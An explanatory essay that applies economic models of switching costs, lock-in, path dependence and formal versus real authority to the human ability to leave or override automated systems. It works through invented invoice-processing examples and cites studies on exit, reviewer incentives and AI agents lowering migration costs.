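# Lock-in, switching costs and the human ability to leave or override automated systems

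## What it means to leave or override an automated system

Lock-in occurs when the cost of moving away from a system exceeds the gain, so the user stays with something they would not choose afresh. Economists developed the idea for bank accounts, photocopiers and computer software, and it applies to automated systems with little change. A firm may be legally free to drop the software that reads its invoices, and a clerk there may be entitled to reject what the software proposes, but both may find that doing so costs more than they can justify. Some AI safety researchers see a related but much larger danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. Their hypothesis is that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the roles they perform, without any sudden takeover. Whether ordinary switching costs support that hypothesis depends on how large the costs are and who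 bears them.

A company might use an AI system to process its incoming invoices. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order and proposes a payment. The company that provides the system is the supplier. The organisation that uses it on its own work, staff or public is the deployer, which here is the company receiving the invoices.

If the deployer grows unhappy with the system, it can exit, that is, stop using it. The company can switch to another supplier, hand the invoices back to people, or stop the activity altogether. It can hardly stop processing invoices, since a firm has to pay its bills, but it can easily drop an extra such as automated fraud scoring if it added the scoring only because the software made it cheap.

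Overriding a system is a smaller act than leaving it. It means replacing or blocking a single decision while the system stays in use, as when a clerk blocks a proposed payment because the bank details look odd. A firm can have one ability without the other. Its clerks may catch every bad payment even though it has no means of doing without the software. Clerks may also approve everything unread at a firm that could change suppliers in a week.

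### What a move costs

A switching cost is everything a user must spend or give up in order to move from the present system to an alternative. The economist Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to one source: the buyer has made an investment that is specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. His examples are homely ones, such as closing a bank account, learning a new software package or giving up an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. For the invoice system the bill might look like this (all the euro figures in the example are invented):

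| Part of the switching cost | What the company pays for | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Fees for the months left on the old agreement | 3,000 |
| Data | Exporting and cleaning old invoices, payee records and approval histories | 4,000 |
| Integration | Connecting the new system to the accounts and the bank | 9,000 |
| Retraining | Staff hours spent learning the new system and its typical mistakes | 5,000 |
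| Service lost during the move | Late payments and missed discounts | 5,000 |
| Fallback capacity | Preparing people and records to process invoices by hand if the move goes wrong | 6,000 |
| Total | | 32,000 |

Fallback capacity means the people, skills, records and equipment available to do the work without the system. It is the easiest part to forget, because a company can run for years without needing it.

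Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) draws two distinctions between kinds of switching costs. The first is between learning costs and transactional costs. Learning costs arise once, so a company that has mastered both systems can go back to the first without learning it again. Transactional costs, such as returning rented equipment, arise at every switch. The second distinction is between real costs and merely contractual ones. The hours that staff spend on retraining are lost to everyone, whereas a termination fee only moves money from the customer to the supplier. A legislature could abolish the fee, but staff would still need retraining. Farrell and Klemperer also count psychological costs, since people tend to shift their preferences towards whatever they have already chosen.

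A deployer can reduce switching costs in advance. Portability, the ability to take data, settings and workflows to another supplier in usable form, lowers data and integration costs. Multi-homing means using several suppliers at once for the same kind of task, such as by sending a fifth of the invoices through a second system. This makes it easier to leave either supplier, but the deployer then pays for two contracts and two integrations every month.

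### When leaving pays

The rule for exit is to leave only if the discounted gains from leaving exceed the switching cost. If the gain is G euros a month, the monthly discount rate is r, the company expects to need such a system for T more months and the switching cost is S, it should leave when

G/(1+r) + G/(1+r)² + … + G/(1+r)ᵀ > S.

If the present supplier charges 5,000 euros a month and a rival offers the same service for 3,000, switching saves 2,000 euros a month. A move that costs 32,000 euros then pays for itself in 16 months. With discounting at 1% a month, the company breaks even only slightly later, during the eighteenth month.

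The company's time horizon matters far more. Over three years the savings are worth about 60,200 euros today, nearly twice the cost of the move, so the company should switch. But if it expects to replace any system it buys within a year because the technology is changing so fast, it can save at most 24,000 euros. That is less than the move costs, so the company stays and overpays by 2,000 euros a month. It is locked in, even though nobody has hidden a fee or broken a promise. Farrell and Klemperer write that "lock-in is seldom absolute", and if the price gap widened to 3,000 euros a month, the company would leave even with a one-year horizon. Its supplier can do the same arithmetic, and formal models of pricing under lock-in start from there.

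The calculation changes if the company returns the work to people. Suppose that two clerks would cost 7,000 euros a month and the system now costs 5,000. The company would then spend 2,000 euros more each month, so there is no payback period. It would also have to recruit and train the clerks and rebuild their routines, at a cost of, say, 40,000 euros. Over three years, the return to human work would cost an extra 112,000 euros before discounting, or about 3,100 a month. To justify this, the company would need benefits worth at least that much outside the wage bill, perhaps from fewer wrong payments or from avoiding outages. The benefits can be large enough if, for example, the system has been paying forged invoices.

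This form of exit in particular gets much harder over time, even if the contract with the supplier and its notice period stay the same. In the first month after the system arrives, the old clerks still work at the company, and it can reverse its decision at almost no cost. Three years later, the clerks have other jobs, and nobody remembers which contractor always bills twice.

### When a reviewer checks

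A clerk is reviewing an automated system's proposed payment of 5,000 euros to a contractor whose bank details changed last week. Of the similar payments that the system lets through, 4% are fraudulent, and the money is never recovered. A phone call to the contractor would show whether this payment is fraudulent. The call is worth 200 euros (4% of 5,000 euros) to those who would bear the loss and takes 4 euros' worth of the clerk's time, so the company has a very strong reason to want the clerk to call.

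The clerk, however, bears perhaps 1% of the loss, through a smaller bonus or an unpleasant conversation. She skips the call because it is worth only 2 euros to her and takes 4 euros' worth of time that she could spend on the queue her manager watches.

More generally, suppose an error has probability p and would cause a loss L, checking costs c, and the reviewer bears a share b of the loss. She checks when b × p × L > c, but those affected want her to check whenever p × L > c. In the example, the company would want her to call whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.08%, but she calls only when it is above 8%, so she skips worthwhile checks between those two thresholds.

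A more accurate system can leave the company worse off. Suppose an older version let through more fraud, so that 10% of such payments were bad. A call was then worth 5 euros to the clerk, so she called every time and caught the fraud. An upgrade cut the rate to 4%, she stopped calling, and the company began losing an average of 200 euros on each payment of this kind.

This rough calculation assumes that the call always exposes the fraud and that the clerk cares only about her own share of the loss, although many people check things out of pride or decency. A small increase in her share, from 1% to a little over 2%, would also be enough to make her call. But the example leaves out reasons not to override the system. She may have to write a justification, and she alone would be blamed for blocking a genuine payment, whereas people rarely get into trouble for agreeing with the system.

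### Complaint, and what gives it weight

A dissatisfied user can also stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is withdrawing from a relationship, and voice is trying to repair it by speaking up. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to speak. Hirschman's definition of exit is broader than the three forms open to a deployer, since it includes workers who quit and citizens who emigrate.

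In a 1974 essay reprinted under the main title of his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) conceded that he had taken costless exit "too much for granted". He gave the example of a firm that buys a specialised input from one of a few possible suppliers. Such a firm often spends a lot of time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one. A company whose clerks have spent two years correcting an invoice system is in much the same position. Hirschman concluded that costly exit makes voice the more attractive choice.

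So lock-in ought to produce more complaints, but suppliers may not act on them. In Hirschman's example, the supplier may also have put money into the relationship and would lose it if the customer left, so both sides have a reason to talk. A supplier that sells standard software to ten thousand customers has put very little into any one of them, so its main reason to act on a complaint is the chance that the customer will leave. The company with the one-year horizon would lose 8,000 euros by leaving. It would therefore not carry out a threat to leave over a fault that costs it 3,000 euros, and a supplier that knows this can put off dealing with the complaint.

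Switching suppliers can also fail to solve the problem. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and never learns that anything is wrong. The same could happen with rival invoice systems that share a fault because they are built on the same AI model. Detailed complaints would then be more useful than leaving, provided someone had a reason to listen.

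### Who bears which cost

The firm that buys the system faces the switching cost in the table, and it alone decides whether to leave. It is usually in the best position of anyone involved because it has a budget and at least some of the figures.

A worker who takes instructions from the system cannot cancel the contract. She can comply, override the system where the rules allow it, or quit. How freely she can refuse depends on her outside option, which is the best alternative she has if she refuses or leaves, such as another job. A warehouse worker with an offer from another depot risks less by refusing an absurd instruction from the scheduling software than a colleague with no offer.

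When many workers are in the colleague's position, the employer has monopsony power, meaning it can set wages and conditions because workers cannot easily move elsewhere. "Monopsony" originally meant a market with a single buyer. Economists now use it whenever changing jobs is slow or costly enough that an employer can make the work worse without losing most of its staff.

Even a worker with the right to override may control very little. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A clerk who can override an automated payment system has formal authority over every payment. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, real authority lies with the people who set the system's thresholds. They may work for the supplier and may never have seen one of the company's invoices.

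Citizens subject to an automated system's decisions have the fewest choices. Someone whose benefit claim goes through a public office's software did not pick the supplier and cannot change it. Unless they give up the claim or leave the country, they can only ask an official for an override. That can mean months without money and a search for proof, sometimes without knowing that software played any part. The official may bear almost none of the loss. If the official's share is a tenth of one percent, a check of the decision that is worth 200 euros to those affected is worth 20 cents to the official who has to make it. Making it easy for the office to leave the system helps the claimant only if the office has its own reason to care about the error.

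### What evidence can show

Researchers can seldom observe these costs directly, so they mostly infer them from behaviour. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of how United States federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from the vendor they already had, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why an agency and a vendor might suit each other. Market data and surveys can show how often customers switch and roughly what would tempt them to, but they show less about customers' motives. A customer who stays may be content or may never have looked at alternatives, and Farrell and Klemperer warn that much empirical work does not separate the cost of searching from the cost of switching.

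Bans and outages force users off a system, so they show what happens to people who would never have left voluntarily, though a one-day outage is poor evidence about a permanent withdrawal. Experiments on override can establish causes by varying one factor, such as the system's accuracy or the reviewer's stake in the result, but the participants' jobs are rarely at risk. Labour-market studies measure how readily workers leave when pay or conditions get worse, often in workplaces with no AI. Case reports on public systems can trace one wrong decision from the software to the person it harmed. Investigators mostly write them about systems that failed, so they don't show how common such failures are.

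Formal models contain no measurements, but they are useful for finding out which assumptions a conclusion depends on, such as whether a low introductory price made up in advance for what customers overpay once they are locked in.

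## Models of switching costs and lock-in

A supplier that can estimate what it would cost a customer to leave can set its price accordingly. In the invoice example, switching costs the company 32,000 euros. If the company expects to need such a system for three more years, its supplier can charge about 1,060 euros a month more than a rival before the company would gain by leaving. If the company plans only one year ahead, the supplier can charge about 2,840 euros a month more. Rival suppliers can make the same calculation before the company signs with any of them, so they offer discounts to win the contract and collect the extra money later. Economists have long argued over whether those early discounts make up for the later overcharge.

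### The two-period model

The core model in the survey by Farrell and Klemperer has two identical suppliers and one buyer, who needs one unit of a service in each of two periods. Suppose providing a unit costs either supplier 50 euros, and switching suppliers between the periods costs the buyer 30 euros. Neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

By the second period the buyer already has a supplier. The rival cannot charge less than its cost of 50 without losing money, so switching costs the buyer at least 50 + 30 = 80 euros. The present supplier can therefore charge just under 80 euros and keep the buyer, making a profit of almost 30.

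In the first period both suppliers want that future profit. If one offers a price of 40 euros, it loses 10 now and makes 30 later, for a net gain of 20, so the other has good reason to offer 39. The undercutting stops only at 20 euros, where the loss of 30 now cancels the profit of 30 later. If c is the unit cost and s the switching cost, the first-period price is c − s and the second-period price is c + s, which add up to 2c.

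The buyer pays 20 euros and then 80, which is the same total as paying 50 twice with free switching. Even a buyer who does not foresee the second price and simply takes the cheapest first offer pays the same total. Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. A familiar example is banks giving presents to people who open an account.

In this model, a high price for existing customers does not show that lock-in has hurt them, since an earlier discount may have made up for it.

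### When buyers end up worse off

Unfortunately, the neat result rests on a lot of assumptions, and buyers can lose when any of several fails.

The model assumes that each buyer needs exactly one unit per period, but real customers use a service more or less depending on its price. At the second-period price of 80 euros, a customer forgoes a use worth 60 to them, although it would cost only 50 to provide. At the first-period price of 20 euros, the same customer takes a use worth 30 that also costs 50 to provide. These choices waste value that the first-period discount does not return to anyone. Klemperer's example is a printer priced below cost with expensive ink, which leads people to buy too many printers and print too little.

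The first price may also have a floor. With a switching cost of 70 instead of 30, the second price would be 120 and the first would have to be minus 20. A supplier may be unwilling to pay people to sign up, since some would take the money and never use the service. If the lowest possible price is zero, the buyer pays 120 in total and the supplier keeps 20.

Switching costs also differ between buyers. At a second-period price of 80 euros, a buyer with a switching cost of only 10 would leave for a rival charging 50, saving 30 on the price. But both suppliers can provide the service for 50, so the move uses up 10 euros' worth of effort without making the service cheaper to produce.

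A buyer's foresight starts to matter once suppliers have different costs. Suppose supplier A will be able to provide the second unit for 40 euros, while supplier B's cost stays at 50. If A wins the buyer, it can charge B's cost plus the switching cost for the second unit, or 50 + 30 = 80. If B wins, it can charge only 40 + 30 = 70. Being locked in to the lower-cost supplier is therefore worse for the buyer, because the alternative is more expensive. A buyer who compares only first-period prices misses this difference of 10 euros.

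Perhaps the most important assumption for automated systems is that the person who pays the high second price also got the low first one. A department head may win praise for a cheap contract and leave the overcharge to a successor. If the overcharge takes the form of worse service, much of it falls on staff and on the people whose claims the system handles, none of whom received the discount.

Klemperer reported in 2005 that most theoretical models support the popular view that switching costs raise suppliers' profits and lower welfare. Suppliers tend to exploit their own customers instead of competing for each other's, and they may spend money on making products incompatible, as Gillette repeatedly did with its razors. Klemperer also acknowledged that there was little convincing empirical evidence, although the few laboratory experiments were consistent with the models.

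Switching costs alone don't usually lead to one supplier taking the whole market. If suppliers have to charge new and existing customers the same price, a supplier with many locked-in customers prefers a high price. A newcomer can then undercut it and win customers who are not yet tied to anyone, so large market shares tend to shrink. A market usually tips towards a single system only if customers care about what other customers choose.

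### Increasing returns to adoption

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if more connecting railways use it. Arthur (1989) studied what happens when two such technologies compete in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

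Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between systems A and B. Some prefer A, which they value at 10 against 8 for B, and the others have the opposite tastes. Each earlier adopter of a system adds 1 to its value. If a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B, the next adopter faces these values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + a | 8 + b |
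| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + a | 10 + b |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if 8 + a > 10 + b, that is, if A leads by more than two adopters. Once A is three adopters ahead, everyone chooses A. Each new adoption extends the lead, so B never catches up.

Until one system leads by three adopters, people follow their own tastes, and each arrival changes the lead by one. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally common, one system gains a three-adopter lead after nine adopters on average. The chance that neither has done so after 21 adopters is below 6%. The order of arrival decides which system wins. If three people who prefer A arrive first and three who prefer B come next, all six choose A. If the same six people arrive alternately, three choose each system.

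A and B are equally good in this example, so it hardly matters which one wins. But B would have far more potential if each of its adopters added 2 to its value instead of 1. If the first three adopters prefer A, they still choose it. The fourth, who prefers B, compares 8 + 3 = 11 from A with 10 from B and also chooses A. The hundredth adopter then gets about 109 from A, but would have got more than 200 from B if everyone before had chosen B. No adopter made a mistake. The first got 10 from A and would have got 8 from B, and had no reason to give up 2 to benefit later adopters.

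Arthur also concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. In the original example, if A leads by 100 adopters, a government that wants the next person to choose B has to offer more than 98 if that person prefers B, and more than 102 if they prefer A. The required subsidy rises by 1 with each additional adopter of A. A small payment to the first few people would have been enough.

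A supplier that owns a technology could make that small payment itself. In the version where B has more potential, B's owner would give the first three adopters a discount if it expected to profit from the hundredth. This is the introductory bargain from the two-period model. Klemperer accepts that it can rescue the better system, but thinks that systems that mature late more often struggle. Arthur's result also holds only if the benefit from other users is large relative to differences in taste. If that benefit could never exceed 2, people who prefer B would keep choosing B however popular A became.

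The benefit of an AI system's popularity comes largely from the tools, data and skills that develop around it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how AI models, development tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills reinforce one another in software production. Firms then adapt their processes to the agents and platforms already in wide use, which makes them more attractive to the next firm. This has the structure of Arthur's model, but Schieferdecker does not measure the size of the effect, which determines whether anyone gets locked in. A company processing invoices gains little just because others use the same system, but it gains more if its accountants learned that system in their last job.

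### QWERTY and what would count as harmful lock-in

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed case of a market stuck with an inferior technology. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout, which dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, won because typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. QWERTY survived the arrival of the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1936. David cited United States Navy experiments in which faster typing on the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

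Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. They criticised the design of the Navy experiments and pointed to a 1956 test for the United States General Services Administration, in which retraining on Dvorak did no better than extra practice on QWERTY. They also doubted that people would pass up such a large gain. This is a strong objection to the claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days. A big office that owned its typewriters and employed its own typists could have switched without waiting for anyone else, so if the claim were true, some offices should have done so.

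Klemperer leaves open whether Dvorak is much better than QWERTY. He argues that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that a better keyboard would be developed later, but nothing would have persuaded early typists to wait for it. The market was therefore not a good test of whether waiting was worthwhile. He also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis's wider scepticism about the importance of network effects is probably a minority view.

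Part of the dispute comes from confusing two questions that Farrell and Klemperer treat separately: whether the market chose well at the time, and whether switching would be worthwhile today. The answers can differ. Suppose 1,000 firms use an old system, and a new one would be worth 50 more to each of them if they all moved. If the move costs each firm 30, each would gain 20 by moving together. But if the new system is worth only 10 more to a firm that moves alone, that firm loses 20, so no firm moves first. This lock-in is harmful because the firms forgo a total gain of 20,000. If the move costs each firm 60 instead, staying with the old system is the right decision, even if everyone wishes the market had originally chosen differently.

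The existence of a better system is therefore not enough to show that lock-in is harmful. The users' total gain from switching must exceed the total cost, including retraining, and something must keep them from switching, such as the difficulty of coordinating. The calculation must also include harm to outsiders, because a system can suit all 1,000 firms and still be bad for the people whose payments it delays.

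### Adopting and abandoning under uncertainty

In the models so far, everyone knows what each system is worth. Avinash Dixit's "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty" (1989) models a firm that does not know how profitable an activity will be and cannot recover what it spends on starting or stopping. The firm waits for unusually good prospects before starting and unusually bad ones before stopping.

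For example, a company might pay 100,000 euros to adopt an automated system and have to pay another 50,000 to return the work to people later. If the company discounts the future at 10% a year and knows that the system's yearly gain over human work will never change, it would adopt the system at any gain above 10,000 euros, the yearly interest on the cost of adoption. It would abandon the system only if the gain turned into a loss of more than 5,000 euros a year, the interest on the cost of returning. Between those two points, it would keep using whichever it already uses, the system or human workers.

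Now suppose that in a year's time the gain will either rise or fall by 20,000 euros, with equal odds, and then stay there. The company can wait a year and adopt only if the gain rises. Because it has this option, it adopts immediately only if the present gain exceeds about 26,700 euros. Likewise, a company that already has the system abandons it immediately only if the loss exceeds about 21,700 euros a year. At a smaller loss, the risk of paying 50,000 euros to escape a loss that was about to disappear is too great.

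| | Adopts if yearly gain exceeds | Abandons if yearly loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain never changes | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Gain will rise or fall by 20,000 after a year | 26,700 | 21,700 |

This changes the exit rule from the invoice example. Suppose a company's system now loses it 20,000 euros a year, and the expected loss is the same for every future year. Leaving would save an expected 200,000 in present value and cost 50,000, so under the simple rule the company should leave today. But it does better to wait a year, because there is an even chance that the loss will vanish. Uncertainty therefore keeps the company in the system even if the supplier does nothing to lock it in.

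The cost of returning to human work may also grow over the years. If it rises from 50,000 to 150,000 euros, the company will tolerate a loss of up to about 31,700 euros a year before it abandons the system. The threshold for adopting stays the same, because a company that adopts at a gain of 26,700 euros a year would still gain 6,700 a year if the bad news came. It does not expect to abandon the system, so the cost of doing so does not affect its decision to adopt.

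"Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may seriously harm society as a whole, not only the companies that adopt it. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the technology is, and some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to go back if disaster strikes. Society learns about the danger over time. Acemoglu and Lensman find that under these conditions adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

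Irreversibility can make it better to wait before adopting a system. Suppose a system would save a public office 4,000 euros a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of also doing the public 20,000 euros' worth of damage a year. A pilot elsewhere will show within a year whether it does this damage. The expected net benefit in the first year is 2,000 euros. Over the ten years, adopting at once is worth 34,400 euros if the office can drop the system after bad news, but only 20,000 if it cannot. Waiting a year is worth 32,400 euros in either case, so it is much better than adopting at once when the office cannot drop the system, and slightly worse when it can.

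An office that ignores the damage to the public counts savings of 40,000 euros from adopting now and 36,000 from waiting, so it adopts now in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt too fast when they do not bear all the damage, and that a uniform restriction on every sector helps but does not fully solve the problem. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more could be lost while the danger is still unknown.

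The case for delay depends on learning something in the meantime. If the damage appears only once most offices use the system, a pilot will not reveal it. The office in the example would then give up 2,000 euros of expected benefit by waiting, without learning about the damage. The case also depends on how hard the system is to undo, which is an empirical question.

### Lock-in and the supplier's effort to prevent harm

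In the models so far, a locked-in customer mainly overpays. More recently, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how a deployer's switching costs affect a supplier's effort to prevent its system from doing harm.

The supplier moves first. It decides how easy to make the system to audit, t, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, e. The deployer adopts the system if t reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it, m. Harm occurs with probability θ − e. Evidence that can support a penalty turns up with probability

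p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

so either better auditability or closer monitoring makes detection more likely.

The deployer monitors because evidence helps it to recover part of its loss. Without lock-in it could recover a share δ. With a switching cost s, it can recover only

δ/(1 + s),

since a supplier has less reason to compensate a customer that cannot credibly threaten to leave. The rest follows in a chain. A higher s lowers the value of evidence, so the deployer monitors less and detection becomes less likely. The supplier then expects fewer penalties and puts less effort into preventing harm.

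Meanwhile, the supplier makes the system exactly as auditable as the rules require, because going further would cost money and raise the supplier's chance of a penalty. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the paperwork is in order but the supplier does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

Their worked example sets θ to 0.6, so harm has a 60% chance if the supplier makes no effort. The auditability requirement is 0.2. Every other parameter is 1, including α, β, δ, the penalty, the cost coefficients and the deployer's exposure to harm. The deployer's choice then satisfies

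m = (0.6 − e)/(1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m),

and the supplier's choice, which cannot exceed 0.6, satisfies

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ.

Δ stands for independent audits, which expose the supplier to penalties whatever the deployer does. The divisor 1 + m reflects a further incentive for the supplier, which knows that the deployer will monitor a safer system less closely. Burnat and Davidson solve the equations for three settings:

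| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Detection without audits | Supplier's effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and audits | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Burnat and Davidson describe these computed numbers as "illustrative rather than calibrated", and nobody has measured a switching cost of 9 or an audit strength of 1 in the model's units.

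The zero in the last row comes entirely from the audits, not from portability. In this example, any Δ above about 0.42 eliminates harm at every level of switching cost. Portability has a much more limited effect. In the same equations, expected harm is about 0.42 under complete lock-in, when s rises without limit, and still about 0.21 when s is zero, so removing switching costs entirely eliminates only half of the harm.

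Portability reduces harm even less when someone other than the deployer bears it, as when a public office's errors harm its claimants. With the deployer's exposure at 0.1 instead of 1, lowering s from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm only from 0.41 to 0.39. Liability tied directly to the harm works better here because the supplier pays whether or not the deployer was watching.

Burnat and Davidson assume the link between lock-in and monitoring, building it into the term δ/(1 + s) rather than deriving it. Hirschman thought that costly exit makes complaint more attractive, which suggests that a locked-in deployer might watch its system more closely because it has no other remedy. Burnat and Davidson's assumption is reasonable if the deployer can get compensation only by threatening to leave, but a high switching cost need not weaken the deployer's position much if it can go to court under a good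 contract.

The model also has only one supplier and one round, and it treats the switching cost as given. A supplier that cares about its reputation with future customers might take more care than the equations imply. However, Burnat and Davidson warn that audits, too, can become proxy compliance. An auditor who depends on the supplier for access and the next contract adds very little to Δ, even if the law counts the work as an audit.

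### Whether AI agents make leaving cheap

These models all treat the switching cost as fixed, but AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, might lower it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that most customers of banks, payroll systems and accounting software stay because leaving is a hassle. They would have to move old data, redirect recurring payments, reconfigure settings and notify everyone they deal with. These tasks are tedious, but it is fairly easy to check whether they have been done correctly. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect agents to handle the whole move, including running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable, so that the effective switching cost would fall towards zero.

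Agents could also make multi-homing easier, so that a customer can try a new system without giving up the old one. Catalini and colleagues think only two kinds of lock-in would last. One comes from context the customer cannot export, such as a history of interactions that has improved the system. The other comes from business partners who refuse to move.

This is an argument about where technology is heading, and Catalini and colleagues offer no data on actual migrations. Whether customers have begun to switch more often is a matter for market statistics. But the invoice example shows what would follow if they were largely right. Suppose that agents remove nine tenths of the cost of data and integration and half the cost of lost service:

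| Part of the switching cost | Before, in euros | With agents, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Data | 4,000 | 400 |
| Integration | 9,000 | 900 |
| Retraining | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Service lost during the move | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Fallback capacity | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 32,000 | 17,800 |

The company with a one-year horizon, which was locked in when switching cost 32,000 euros, would now save more than it spends by leaving, so it should leave. The most that its supplier could overcharge falls from about 2,840 euros a month to 1,580, though the cost of switching is still substantial.

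In the simplest two-period model, however, lower switching costs would not save buyers anything. If the switching cost falls from 30 to 10, the second price drops from 80 to 60, but the first rises from 20 to 40. Buyers gain only where the model fails, for example because they were overpaying over the two periods combined or because the high second price discouraged useful work. Such failures are common enough to matter, but falling prices for existing customers would not prove that one had occurred.

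Catalini and colleagues also expect platforms to respond by restricting automated access and demanding proof that a human is present. Whether platforms can do this depends, in their view, on how the law classifies agents. A platform can shut out an agent that the law treats as mere automation, but if the law treats the agent as the user, the customer can insist on taking the data along. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, adds that software suppliers can use the same technology to tie customers in more closely, through personalised features and assistants that work only on the supplier's platform.

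Klotz also doubts that agents can handle every migration. As of early 2026, he judges them good at well-specified, self-contained tasks but poor at moving old systems full of undocumented connections and unwritten business rules. This obstacle to cheap switching is the most likely to shrink as agents improve, because the others depend less on technical skill.

**Trust** in a new system takes time to build. After two years, a company's clerks know roughly which invoices the old system gets wrong, but they don't know this about the new one. An agent can help by running both systems on the same invoices and listing every disagreement, but someone who knows the right answer still has to settle those disagreements. Catalini and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper that human checking is becoming the scarce resource as the cost of execution falls. Their optimism about migration relies on checks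 being easy, but it is easier to check that a record arrived than that it was the correct record.

**Certification and liability** can make an old system attractive even when a better one is ready. Klotz points to European rules for finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices, which require documentation that established suppliers have spent years preparing. An agent can draft such documents, but it cannot grant approval or be held liable. A firm that uses coding agents to build its own replacement becomes responsible for any faults, since the agents' providers disclaim responsibility for the code. Catalini and colleagues agree that an approved way of checking an AI system becomes exceptionally hard to replace in regulated industries.

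**Accumulated memory** is a newer kind of switching cost. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, observe that an AI assistant can retain years of conversations, preferences and commitments that its user has forgotten. A user who leaves has to teach a new assistant from scratch and may lose the only good record of those conversations. Dorri and Zwick expect the loss to be psychological as well as practical when the conversations were intimate. They predict that such memory will favour the leading firms unless users have strong rights to take it with them.

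Dorri and Zwick have not tested this prediction, and an agent could reduce parts of the switching cost. If the supplier allows an export, an agent can move the stored conversations and notes in minutes, but it cannot copy what the old supplier's model has learned from those conversations. The size of this cost therefore depends heavily on how each system stores what it learns, and on whether the law covers only the raw records or also the inferences drawn from them.

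A company that relies on agents to escape its suppliers also becomes dependent on the agents' provider. Klotz thinks this dependence is usually less of a burden, since several providers offer comparable models and a firm that builds its own software keeps the code. Schieferdecker is more worried, because lock-in can move from the finished software to the tools used to make it. Firms can adapt their workflows, tests and stored knowledge to one AI model until they can no longer produce or change software without it.

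Agents here lower only the cost of moving from one automated system to another. They can do little about the 40,000 euros the company would need to rebuild a team of clerks. Competition could even make a return to human work more expensive. If easier switching pushes the price of the system down from 5,000 to 3,000 euros a month, the extra cost of employing two clerks instead doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 euros a month. Over three years, the full cost of going back, including rebuilding the team, rises from 112,000 to 184,000 euros.

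## Models of who decides and of skills lost through disuse

Returning to human work also gets harder if no one on staff still knows enough to overrule or replace the system. Economists have long had a model of how people with the right to decide stop deciding. More recent models describe how people lose the skill they would need to start again.

### The right to decide and the information to use it

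Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997) describes a manager and a subordinate choosing among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one is so bad that nobody would pick blindly. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed manager picks her favourite. An uninformed manager does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to do nothing, provided their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the manager could veto every proposal.

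How hard the manager looks depends on how well informed the subordinate is. Suppose her own favourite is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80. If being informed with probability E costs her 50E² in effort, her best choice is E = 1 − 0.8e. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented unless a source is named.)

| Chance that the subordinate is informed | Manager decides | Subordinate decides | Nobody decides |
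|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 65% | 7% |

The manager has the same formal authority in both rows, but she makes fewer than half as many decisions when her subordinate is better informed. She isn't neglecting her job, since after subtracting her effort she gets an average of 76 in the second row, compared with 58 in the first.

Most of this also applies when the subordinate is an automated system and the manager is the person who reviews its proposals. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate without changing formal authority, including an overloaded manager and urgent decisions. Both conditions hold for a clerk who has to approve two hundred payments before lunch.

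In the original model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts in less effort, which gives the manager a reason to interfere less or even to hand over the formal right to decide. This effect doesn't carry over to software, which isn't discouraged when a clerk rejects its proposals. For the deployer, the only downsides of frequent overrides are the reviewer's time and the harm from overrides that turn out to be wrong.

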